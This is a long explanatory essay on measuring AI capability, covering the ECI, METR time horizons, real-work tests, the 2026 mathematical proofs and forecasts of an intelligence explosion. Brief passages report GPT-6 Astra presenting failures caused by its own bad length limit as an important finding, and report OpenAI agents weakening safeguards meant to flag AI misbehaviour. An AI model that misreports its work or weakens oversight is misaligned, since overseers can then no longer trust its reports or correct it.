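Lewis's first objection is that the steps come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues assumed for convenience. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another from 88% to 98%. The second improvement is about 4.7 times as large as the first on a logistic curve, but the two are equal on a straight line. Lewis reports that a straight line with cut-off ends fits the scores as well as the logistic curve (it explains 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4%), so comparing their fit cannot settle which one to use.

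Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Models' ECI scores correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, so the broad picture barely depends on the curve. He worries more about the benchmarks, which researchers design to separate the models that exist at the time. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The ECI also began to rise faster in 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared. Progress may have sped up, or researchers may have begun testing models on exactly what the new ones were good at. Lewis admits that his evidence for the second explanation is far from conclusive.

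The index also gives some odd results if we treat its steps as real amounts. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, or that their data on the older models was too limited. Lewis argues that the sizes of the jumps are products of the method, so we shouldn't expect them to match people's impressions.

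The same progress can look explosive when it is measured in a different unit. The research organisation METR reports each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of 60 minutes succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is only 1.3, compared with more than eight from one minute to 293. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, sharing 85% of its variation. A graph of the ECI is therefore fairly straight, while a graph of time horizons curves steeply upwards, although both largely show the same improvement.

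Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid a thermometer used, and physicists needed a theory of heat to resolve the difference. Lewis thinks AI researchers might eventually find a comparable theory, since they can reset a model, test it again and remove parts of it, which they cannot do to a person. But the two kinds of thermometer differed only slightly, while different measures of AI progress produce curves with different shapes.

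These objections weaken claims about the pace of progress more than they weaken rankings of models. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is usually more capable, and stretching the scale cannot change the models' order. Comparisons between models and people are less secure because they also depend on which abilities the scale combines. People differ from one another mainly along one dimension and models mainly along another, and Lewis thinks the two are only weakly related.

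He recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. Someone worried about computer security, for example, could count attacks or look at the price of insurance against them. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests tracking milestones and comparing different models' outputs side by side. People can be included in such comparisons without being placed on a scale. If an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove, that is evidence that it is ahead of them on that problem, whatever score either would get.

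## Does a higher score mean more gets done in the world?

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to do somewhat better at work, and AI models that score higher on benchmarks can usually complete longer tasks. But results also depend on much besides the score. In November 2026, the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

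### Test scores and job performance

For more than 20 years, the usual figure for the correlation between mental test scores and job performance was 0.51. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published it in 1998, using data on more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. Such studies mostly measure job performance by a supervisor's rating.

The raw correlation was only about half as large, and two corrections raised it. The first adjusts for supervisors' disagreements about the same worker, a random error that weakens correlations. The second adjusts for the range of ability, which may be narrower among employees than among applicants because employers turn some applicants away. A narrow range also weakens correlations, which is why height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players.

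In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overdone the second correction by adjusting the results as if the test had decided who was hired. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had generally not used that test to choose them. Without the adjustment, the estimate fell to 0.31.

Statistical corrections can change the correlation considerably. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.24 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6. Dividing 0.24 by the square root of 0.6 to correct for the ratings' unreliability gives 0.31. If employees' scores are also only two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores, the standard correction for that raises the figure to 0.44.

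In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that people already in a job can still have a narrow range of ability, because employers also select on things that correlate with it. This is true, but the effect may be small. If an employer hires the better half of applicants on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the spread of test scores among those hired is still about 92% of the original. Correcting for that would only raise 0.31 to about 0.33. Several rounds of selection would narrow the range further, and researchers often don't know how a firm chose its staff. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues looked only at studies from this century and got 0.22. A figure near 0.3 now seems easier to defend than one near 0.5.

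### What a correlation of 0.3 can predict

If scores and performance both follow normal curves, each estimate has the following consequences:

| Correlation | Variance in performance that scores account for | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is the better worker | Average performance of the top-scoring fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% | 0.31 standard deviations above the mean |
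| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 0.43 above |
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% | 0.71 above |

An employer that hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from an average improvement of 0.43 standard deviations. Someone choosing between two applicants gains much less, because picking the higher scorer is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

If IQ and job performance have a correlation of 0.3, a person with an IQ of 136 has an expected performance at about the 76th percentile. More than a fifth of such people would be below-average workers. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone's score went up. Practising matrix puzzles for a month might raise an accountant's score by several points without improving their work.

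### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is good evidence that extra ability keeps mattering at high levels, contrary to the popular belief that it stops mattering above some threshold, often put at an IQ of 120. The study gave the SAT to children aged 12 or 13. Because the exam is meant for people about to leave school, it could separate children who would all have got the top score on an ordinary test.

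In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics on an exam they took as children, more than 25 years earlier. Among people with the same level of degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. An earlier follow-up of 320 people whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000 found that they pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate.

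These results are compatible with a correlation of only 0.3 between ability and achievement. If 1% of the population reaches some achievement, that correlation implies about a 4% chance for someone who only just makes the top 1% in ability and about a 10% chance for someone at the 1-in-10,000 level. The chance more than doubles within the top 1%, but most people at the 1-in-10,000 level still don't reach the achievement.

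The participants came from talent searches, which children enter because a parent or teacher encourages them, so ability was probably not their only advantage. The kind of ability mattered as well as the amount. Among 2,409 participants, those better at mathematics than verbal reasoning tended towards science and patents, while those better at verbal reasoning tended towards the humanities and writing.

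### AI scores and the length of tasks

AI models have no careers to follow, but METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, comes closer to useful work than an exam score does. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had tested to fit an equation that predicts the time horizon from the capability scores behind the ECI, and kept the other 40% to check it:

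time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

For GPT-5, with a capability *C* of 2.65, this gives a time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. The capability scores share 85% of their variation with the logarithm of the time horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. For single benchmarks, the median share was only 62%.

The models ranged from GPT-4 or weaker to GPT-5, and a wide range strengthens correlations just as a narrow one weakens them, so the correlation of 0.92 can't be compared directly with 0.3. If recent models' capabilities were only a fifth as spread out, the correlation among them would be about 0.42, by the same formula that psychologists use for employees. The ECI is therefore a good guide to whether a 2026 model will do more than a 2023 model, but it is much less useful for choosing which of this month's models to buy.

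Leading models also differ in what they are good at. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led on programming benchmarks, with 167 against Astra's 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came first overall but was bad at software engineering, so a firm that chose it for programming because of its overall rank could be disappointed.

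METR's tasks are still tests, with clear instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure. The same is largely true of the work-like benchmarks that a plain average predicted fairly well in Zhu's study, whereas most jobs are less clearly defined.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI has an unusually direct record of what its models get done, because its own researchers hand them work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, completed a research task without human help:

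| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work, even for agents with the same general ability. From August to mid-October, the same agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

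Agents succeeded on 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks. If they had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, their success rate on the six-hour tasks would have been 21%. Length may not be the main source of difficulty. Researchers may also give agents long tasks only when they think the agents can manage them.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the doubling since March could therefore come from people learning which jobs suit an agent. That part would still be a real gain in what gets done, but not in the models' ability.

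Epoch AI avoided this problem by giving every model the same work. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the work. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. It would need a chance of about 93% on each to deliver acceptable work even half the time. Requirements are rarely independent, but the work of a model with this score would still fall well short of what an employer could use without checking.

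Some of the errors were failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better when the task was clearly defined. Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

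A month later Epoch AI tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Epoch AI is one small organisation whose staff do demanding research, so models may already meet the standard in more routine jobs. Still, the highest general scores available in late 2026 were not enough to meet it at Epoch AI.

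### What stands between a good idea and a result

Even a perfect thinker has to wait for things that thinking cannot speed up. Suppose a research project takes 10 days of thought and 20 days in the laboratory. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project from 30 days to 20, which is only 1.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and a machine does it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

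1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Experiments often slow biology down. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) describes tests in which 35 of 322 proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design attached to their targets. Somebody had to make and test about nine proteins for each success. A more intelligent model might need only two or three, so intelligence can replace some experiments, but not all of them as long as nobody can tell from the design alone which proteins will work.

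O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmark tasks. That may be cheap for a hard legal question, but few people would pay it to sort an email. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks are worth.

Other obstacles involve people. A new drug needs volunteers for its trials and a regulator's approval, and a reorganisation needs the cooperation of staff. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that these tasks are only part of most jobs.

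People also have to decide how much an AI system may do without asking. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Asking takes time, but there are reasons for caution. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems.

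Reliability determines how much of a machine's work people must check. The day after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics has proof-checking software that can catch such mistakes, and OpenAI had supplied formal versions of many proofs. No equivalent software exists for a marketing plan, so someone has to read it. If reading and correcting the plan takes as long as writing it would have, the machine has saved no time.

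### Speed, copies and cost

An IQ score also leaves out much of what makes machines useful, including speed. An untimed puzzle test gives the same score for the same answers, whether they take a minute or all day. Customers can pay for some extra speed from an AI system. Anthropic will run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), an arrangement no one can make with a human worker.

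The larger difference is that a model can be copied. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, whereas a second copy of a model needs only another set of chips to run on. The copies share everything the developer put into the model, and an improvement can reach all of them at once. Some people already work with several copies at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The Rundown AI reports that agents inside OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as before.

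Longer running time does not necessarily mean more useful work, and some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop". METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much progress results. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it could not run a controlled experiment. If something similar holds at OpenAI, several extra days of machine labour per researcher may yield less than a doubling of progress, which would still be an enormous effect that no puzzle score could have predicted.

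Researchers evidently value AI help. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people may be more willing to say they would give up colleagues than to do it.

Low cost is an advantage mainly where a small or older model is good enough. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but this labour is still not cheap. However, a company can increase it tenfold in an afternoon and stop paying for it the next day, which matters when work comes in bursts.

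### Which way an IQ figure errs

An IQ score overstates what an AI system can get done if the system can't work unsupervised. Even rare errors add up over a long job if the system never notices them. A person with the same puzzle score would usually notice that something had gone wrong and go back to fix it. Puzzle tests don't measure this difference, because a mistake on one puzzle doesn't affect the next.

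An IQ score understates how much work a system can do when it runs as many fast copies. A thousand copies, each working at ten times human speed, could do 10,000 days of human work in a day, or about 40 years of one person's career, without any copy having a higher IQ.

Having more people or more copies of a model does not fully make up for lower ability, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and voted on it. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Copies of a single model may gain less from working together than those players did, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

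How much the copies add therefore depends on whether anyone can easily recognise a good answer. A model that succeeds at 46% of its tasks would succeed at least once in five tries 95% of the time if its errors were independent. A mathematician with a proof checker could start thousands of attempts and look only at the one that passed. But someone with five conflicting plans for a company's future would still have to work out which, if any, was good.

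## Will AI systems surpass people in every kind of thinking?

AI systems already surpass the best people at some kinds of thinking, most strikingly at proving mathematical conjectures, but not at every kind. Somebody who says that AI is smarter than humans, or soon will be, may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI beats most people on many tests | True |
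| AI beats the best people in some fields | True, for example in chess and in finding proofs |
| AI beats the best people in every field | False |
| AI outperforms all of humanity working together | False in general, though true of a few narrow tasks such as chess |

Scores on puzzles and science exams are enough to establish the weakest claim. The claim that AI systems surpass people in every field is false as long as models misread photographs that most people understand, or produce work that Epoch AI would not accept from an employee. Superintelligence is a stricter standard, because the system must be much better than the best people.

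Outperforming humanity as a whole is even harder, because people achieve most things together. No physicist could build a particle accelerator alone, and a machine that was a better physicist than anyone alive would still have to outdo thousands of physicists working together.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Chess programs have beaten every human player for about 20 years, but chess has fixed rules and a small board. Famous open problems in mathematics are a better test of AI against experts, because experts have spent decades on them.

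djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked such problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people working with them. Fewer than 32 had fallen between 1992 and 2025, and no earlier year had seen more than four. That is a rate of 64 a year, compared with less than one a year before.

The largest batch of mathematical results came from OpenAI on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the total at 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Of these results, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,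 the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Leech and his co-authors guess very roughly that this would cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes each success about 11 times as expensive, which is still cheap for a problem that had occupied specialists for years.

One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Suppose you want to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as finding the best answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof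 introduces a "completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Aaronson also describes a result on quantum computing that contradicted what most experts, including him, had expected, so the model can't have reached it by following their hunches. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. Mathematicians also move ideas between distant areas, but no one person knows every area.

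Counterexamples account for only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. In djbinder's top 300 problems, they make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. These figures don't support the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying a great many cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion, or less than one part in 100 million.

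The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept it. So the theorem is true, although nobody can yet explain why in a lecture.

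This proof is weaker evidence than OpenAI's results of what AI can do on its own. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude helped an excellent mathematician prove something no mathematician had proved before, but it is unknown whether Claude would have found the proof alone.

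OpenAI's model had already proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the estimate much less tightly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, which they had not managed for most of the other proofs.

### Proving is one part of mathematics

Mathematicians also choose questions, build theories and explain their work to one another. So far, AI is bad at explaining. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed an AI system's help to read it.

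The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He is right, but OpenAI chose the problems for its model to solve, so its results could not have provided such evidence. Good questions may be scarcer than the ability to answer them. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, compares this to a drought beside an ocean. Anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few are instructive, and AI is using those up. At the pace of the past six months, the 68 problems left on djbinder's list would last about a year, although they may well be harder than the ones already solved.

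Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reverses Ord's point, arguing that if AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million) without being able to ask good questions, then a great deal is possible without that ability. Both are right, since AI has passed the best people at finding proofs of precisely stated conjectures, but nobody has shown that it has passed them at mathematics as a whole.

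### A machine that designs better machines

The classic argument that AI will surpass people at everything comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

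Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything and concludes that far more capable machines would follow, so it can't show that anyone will build the first one. Patel's version assumes only a system that is very good at AI research, though it may be mediocre at everything else. If that system makes the next one better in every field, a lead in AI research turns into a lead in all of them.

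He thinks AI research, like mathematics, suits today's models because a computer can check the results. For example, it can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction errors on unseen text. AI companies also care much less than mathematicians about why something works, so solving problems by persistence is more useful to them. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

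A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody first has to define the measure that the machine improves, and that this is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good general measures exist, and suggests testing how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. But GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and in the same season it fell well short of the standard for Epoch AI's staff. A system can do very well on such a measure and still lack much of what people mean by general ability.

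Patel has a better answer about training data. He and a student compared the data and model designs used from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. AI researchers do this without experts in other subjects, and an automated AI researcher presumably could too. The study covered only the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text, and later stages may depend more on outside expertise.

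### Does the feedback speed up or die out?

Even if AI systems can improve AI systems, the improvements may come more and more slowly. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, with twice as many researchers to supply it. So the time it takes changes by a factor of

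2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and small differences in *r* have an enormous effect on how long that takes if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 1.7 years |
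| 1 | just as long | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 510 years |

Nobody has measured *r* for AI research well enough to say which row is closest, and it need not stay constant.

The calculation also leaves out experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a thousand times as many researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Better software reduces the computation some experiments need, because a smaller model can then show the same thing, but researchers still need to test ideas at full size.

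Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that a fixed stock of chips and data could support many rounds of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than not that it could. Most of the difference between their forecasts comes from this disagreement.

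### How much room is there above people?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could be far more intelligent than people. A speed superintelligence would think as people do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of a great many minds that work well together. A quality superintelligence would think better than people, not just faster, in the way that people think better than other apes.

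Bostrom's argument that AI systems could be more intelligent than people relies partly on physics. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, so they need almost a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light covers about 250 kilometres in that time. A data centre can also be larger than a skull and use more power than the brain's roughly 20 watts.

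These figures show that the brain isn't close to any physical limit on speed or size. But a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, because today's models need a vast number of processor cycles for each word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, which is roughly 30 times the speed of speech but far below the ratio between the speeds of a processor and a neuron.

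Collective superintelligence may be the shortest route to outperforming humanity. The world has about 9 million full-time researchers. A million copies of a model that matched a good researcher and worked ten times as fast would do more hours' worth of research than all of them. However, the copies would tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and nobody has yet built a model that matches a good researcher at the whole job.

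Quality is the hardest of the three to reason about, because people can't easily describe a way of thinking that is beyond them. But the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows that modest changes to a brain can let it understand whole new subjects. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest possible step of this kind, although it may have.

Yudkowsky's picture, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a much longer line, leads to a prediction about timing. AI should take a long time to reach the ordinary person and then pass Einstein almost at once. The record depends on the task:

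| Task | From ordinary human level to the best |
| --- | --- |
| Chess | About 30 years (a club-level program in 1967, Deep Blue in 1997) |
| Solving mathematical problems | About two years (few school competition problems in 2024, a Millennium Prize problem in 2026) |
| Understanding what a photograph implies | Not yet at the ordinary level |

Mathematics fits his prediction well. In July 2025, models matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved 16 months later. Chess doesn't fit it at all. The distance between an ordinary person and a genius therefore seems short for some abilities and long for others, so a system might surpass a genius in one subject years before it matches the least able people in another.

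### Arguments for limits and delay

Two years before *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet wrote an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, on the grounds that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain works as part of a body, in an environment and a culture, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Children who grow up without human company don't invent civilisation, and most people with extremely high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary. So he saw no reason to expect that a better brain alone would lead to an explosion.

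Chollet's argument is a good one against a genius isolated from human culture and tools. It has less force against language models, which start from the written record of human culture and can use the same software and libraries as everyone else. OpenAI's model proved theorems without a body. The argument is more plausible for work where much of the knowledge was never written down, such as running a kitchen or calming a frightened patient.

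He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, yet it has not exploded. Progress stays roughly steady while the effort grows exponentially. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

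But the same figures can also support the other side. Over those roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times and chip density about 21 times. Progress looks steady only if we count doublings. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, *r* would have been around 5 and progress would have accelerated sharply. This never happened because denser chips don't design chips. AI may differ from earlier technologies here, if better models do the work of more researchers.

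Intelligence probably can't grow without limit, but a limit would stop machines from surpassing people only if it were close to the human level. Cars, for example, can't go infinitely fast, but they are much faster than people. Kelly, who doubts that minds can be ranked at all, also asked why anyone believes that intelligence can grow without limit when nothing else in the physical universe does. He gave no reason to think that the limit is close to the human level.

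Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the term "general intelligence". In December 2025 he said that people only seem general to themselves, because they can't imagine the problems they are blind to. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved as hunter-gatherers and went on to invent chess and airliners.

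LeCun answered that a brain can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways to sort the signals from an optic nerve into two classes. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can carry 2^1,000,000 different signals, which can be sorted into two classes in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways. The connections in a brain hold perhaps 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain can carry out at most 2^(10¹⁵) of those ways.

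The count is correct, but nearly all of those ways of sorting are random, and no creature would ever need them. Hassabis is talking about what people can learn in the world they live in, while LeCun is talking about all conceivable tasks. Neither position implies that people will stay ahead. If people are narrow specialists, machines have less to match. LeCun has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, though he doubts that language models will do it.

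Experiments and physical work are the most likely causes of delay. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the speed of its progress in 2026 is a poor guide to how fast biology or engineering will advance. Thinking well about cells or bridges also requires observing how they behave. An AI system could learn some of this from recorded data or simulations, but it could learn the rest only as fast as experiments can be run. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use so far for any of OpenAI's 372 results, although he expects people to find uses for the ideas in them.

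### Forecasts and statements in late 2026

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November, Sam Altman said that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, and "now it's mostly smarter than them". *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026) treats the remark as marketing. Altman was comparing AI with scientists, not with people in every field, and he qualified the claim with "mostly". The mathematical results support his claim for solving well-defined problems. There is no such support for choosing problems or judging results, which are also part of a scientist's work. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of its own badly set length limit for an important finding.

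Three weeks later, Patel said AI systems were still worse than people at almost everything, because although GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, it couldn't edit his videos. He and Altman largely agree about what the models can do, but Altman was comparing them with people on the hardest intellectual problems, while Patel was comparing them across the jobs in an economy.

They disagree more about where AI is heading, as do other recent forecasters. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports an even shorter forecast by Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Katja Grace and colleagues got much longer forecasts when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, in the largest survey of its kind at the time.

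| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | November 2026 | A 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
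| Erdil | November 2026 | A 10% to 20% chance of such an explosion before 2029, and full automation by 2040 as the median |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | A 50% chance by 2047 that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |

The dates refer to different events. Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, which includes plumbing and nursing, so it could be about right even if AI beats the best experts at every kind of thinking by 2030. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That is faster progress than most researchers expected in 2023.

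The survey is now badly out of date, because it came before the first models that reason at length. Its forecasts also can't be very precise, because they depended so much on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

The individual forecasts have a different weakness. Patel chooses guests who have thought hard about an intelligence explosion, and such people are more likely than others to expect one. But even the most doubtful person in the table gives a 10% to 20% chance within three years, which is high for an event of this size. The mathematical results should also make people less confident in long forecasts. In 2024, the leading models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and very few people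 expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled two years later.

### Could people become more intelligent too?

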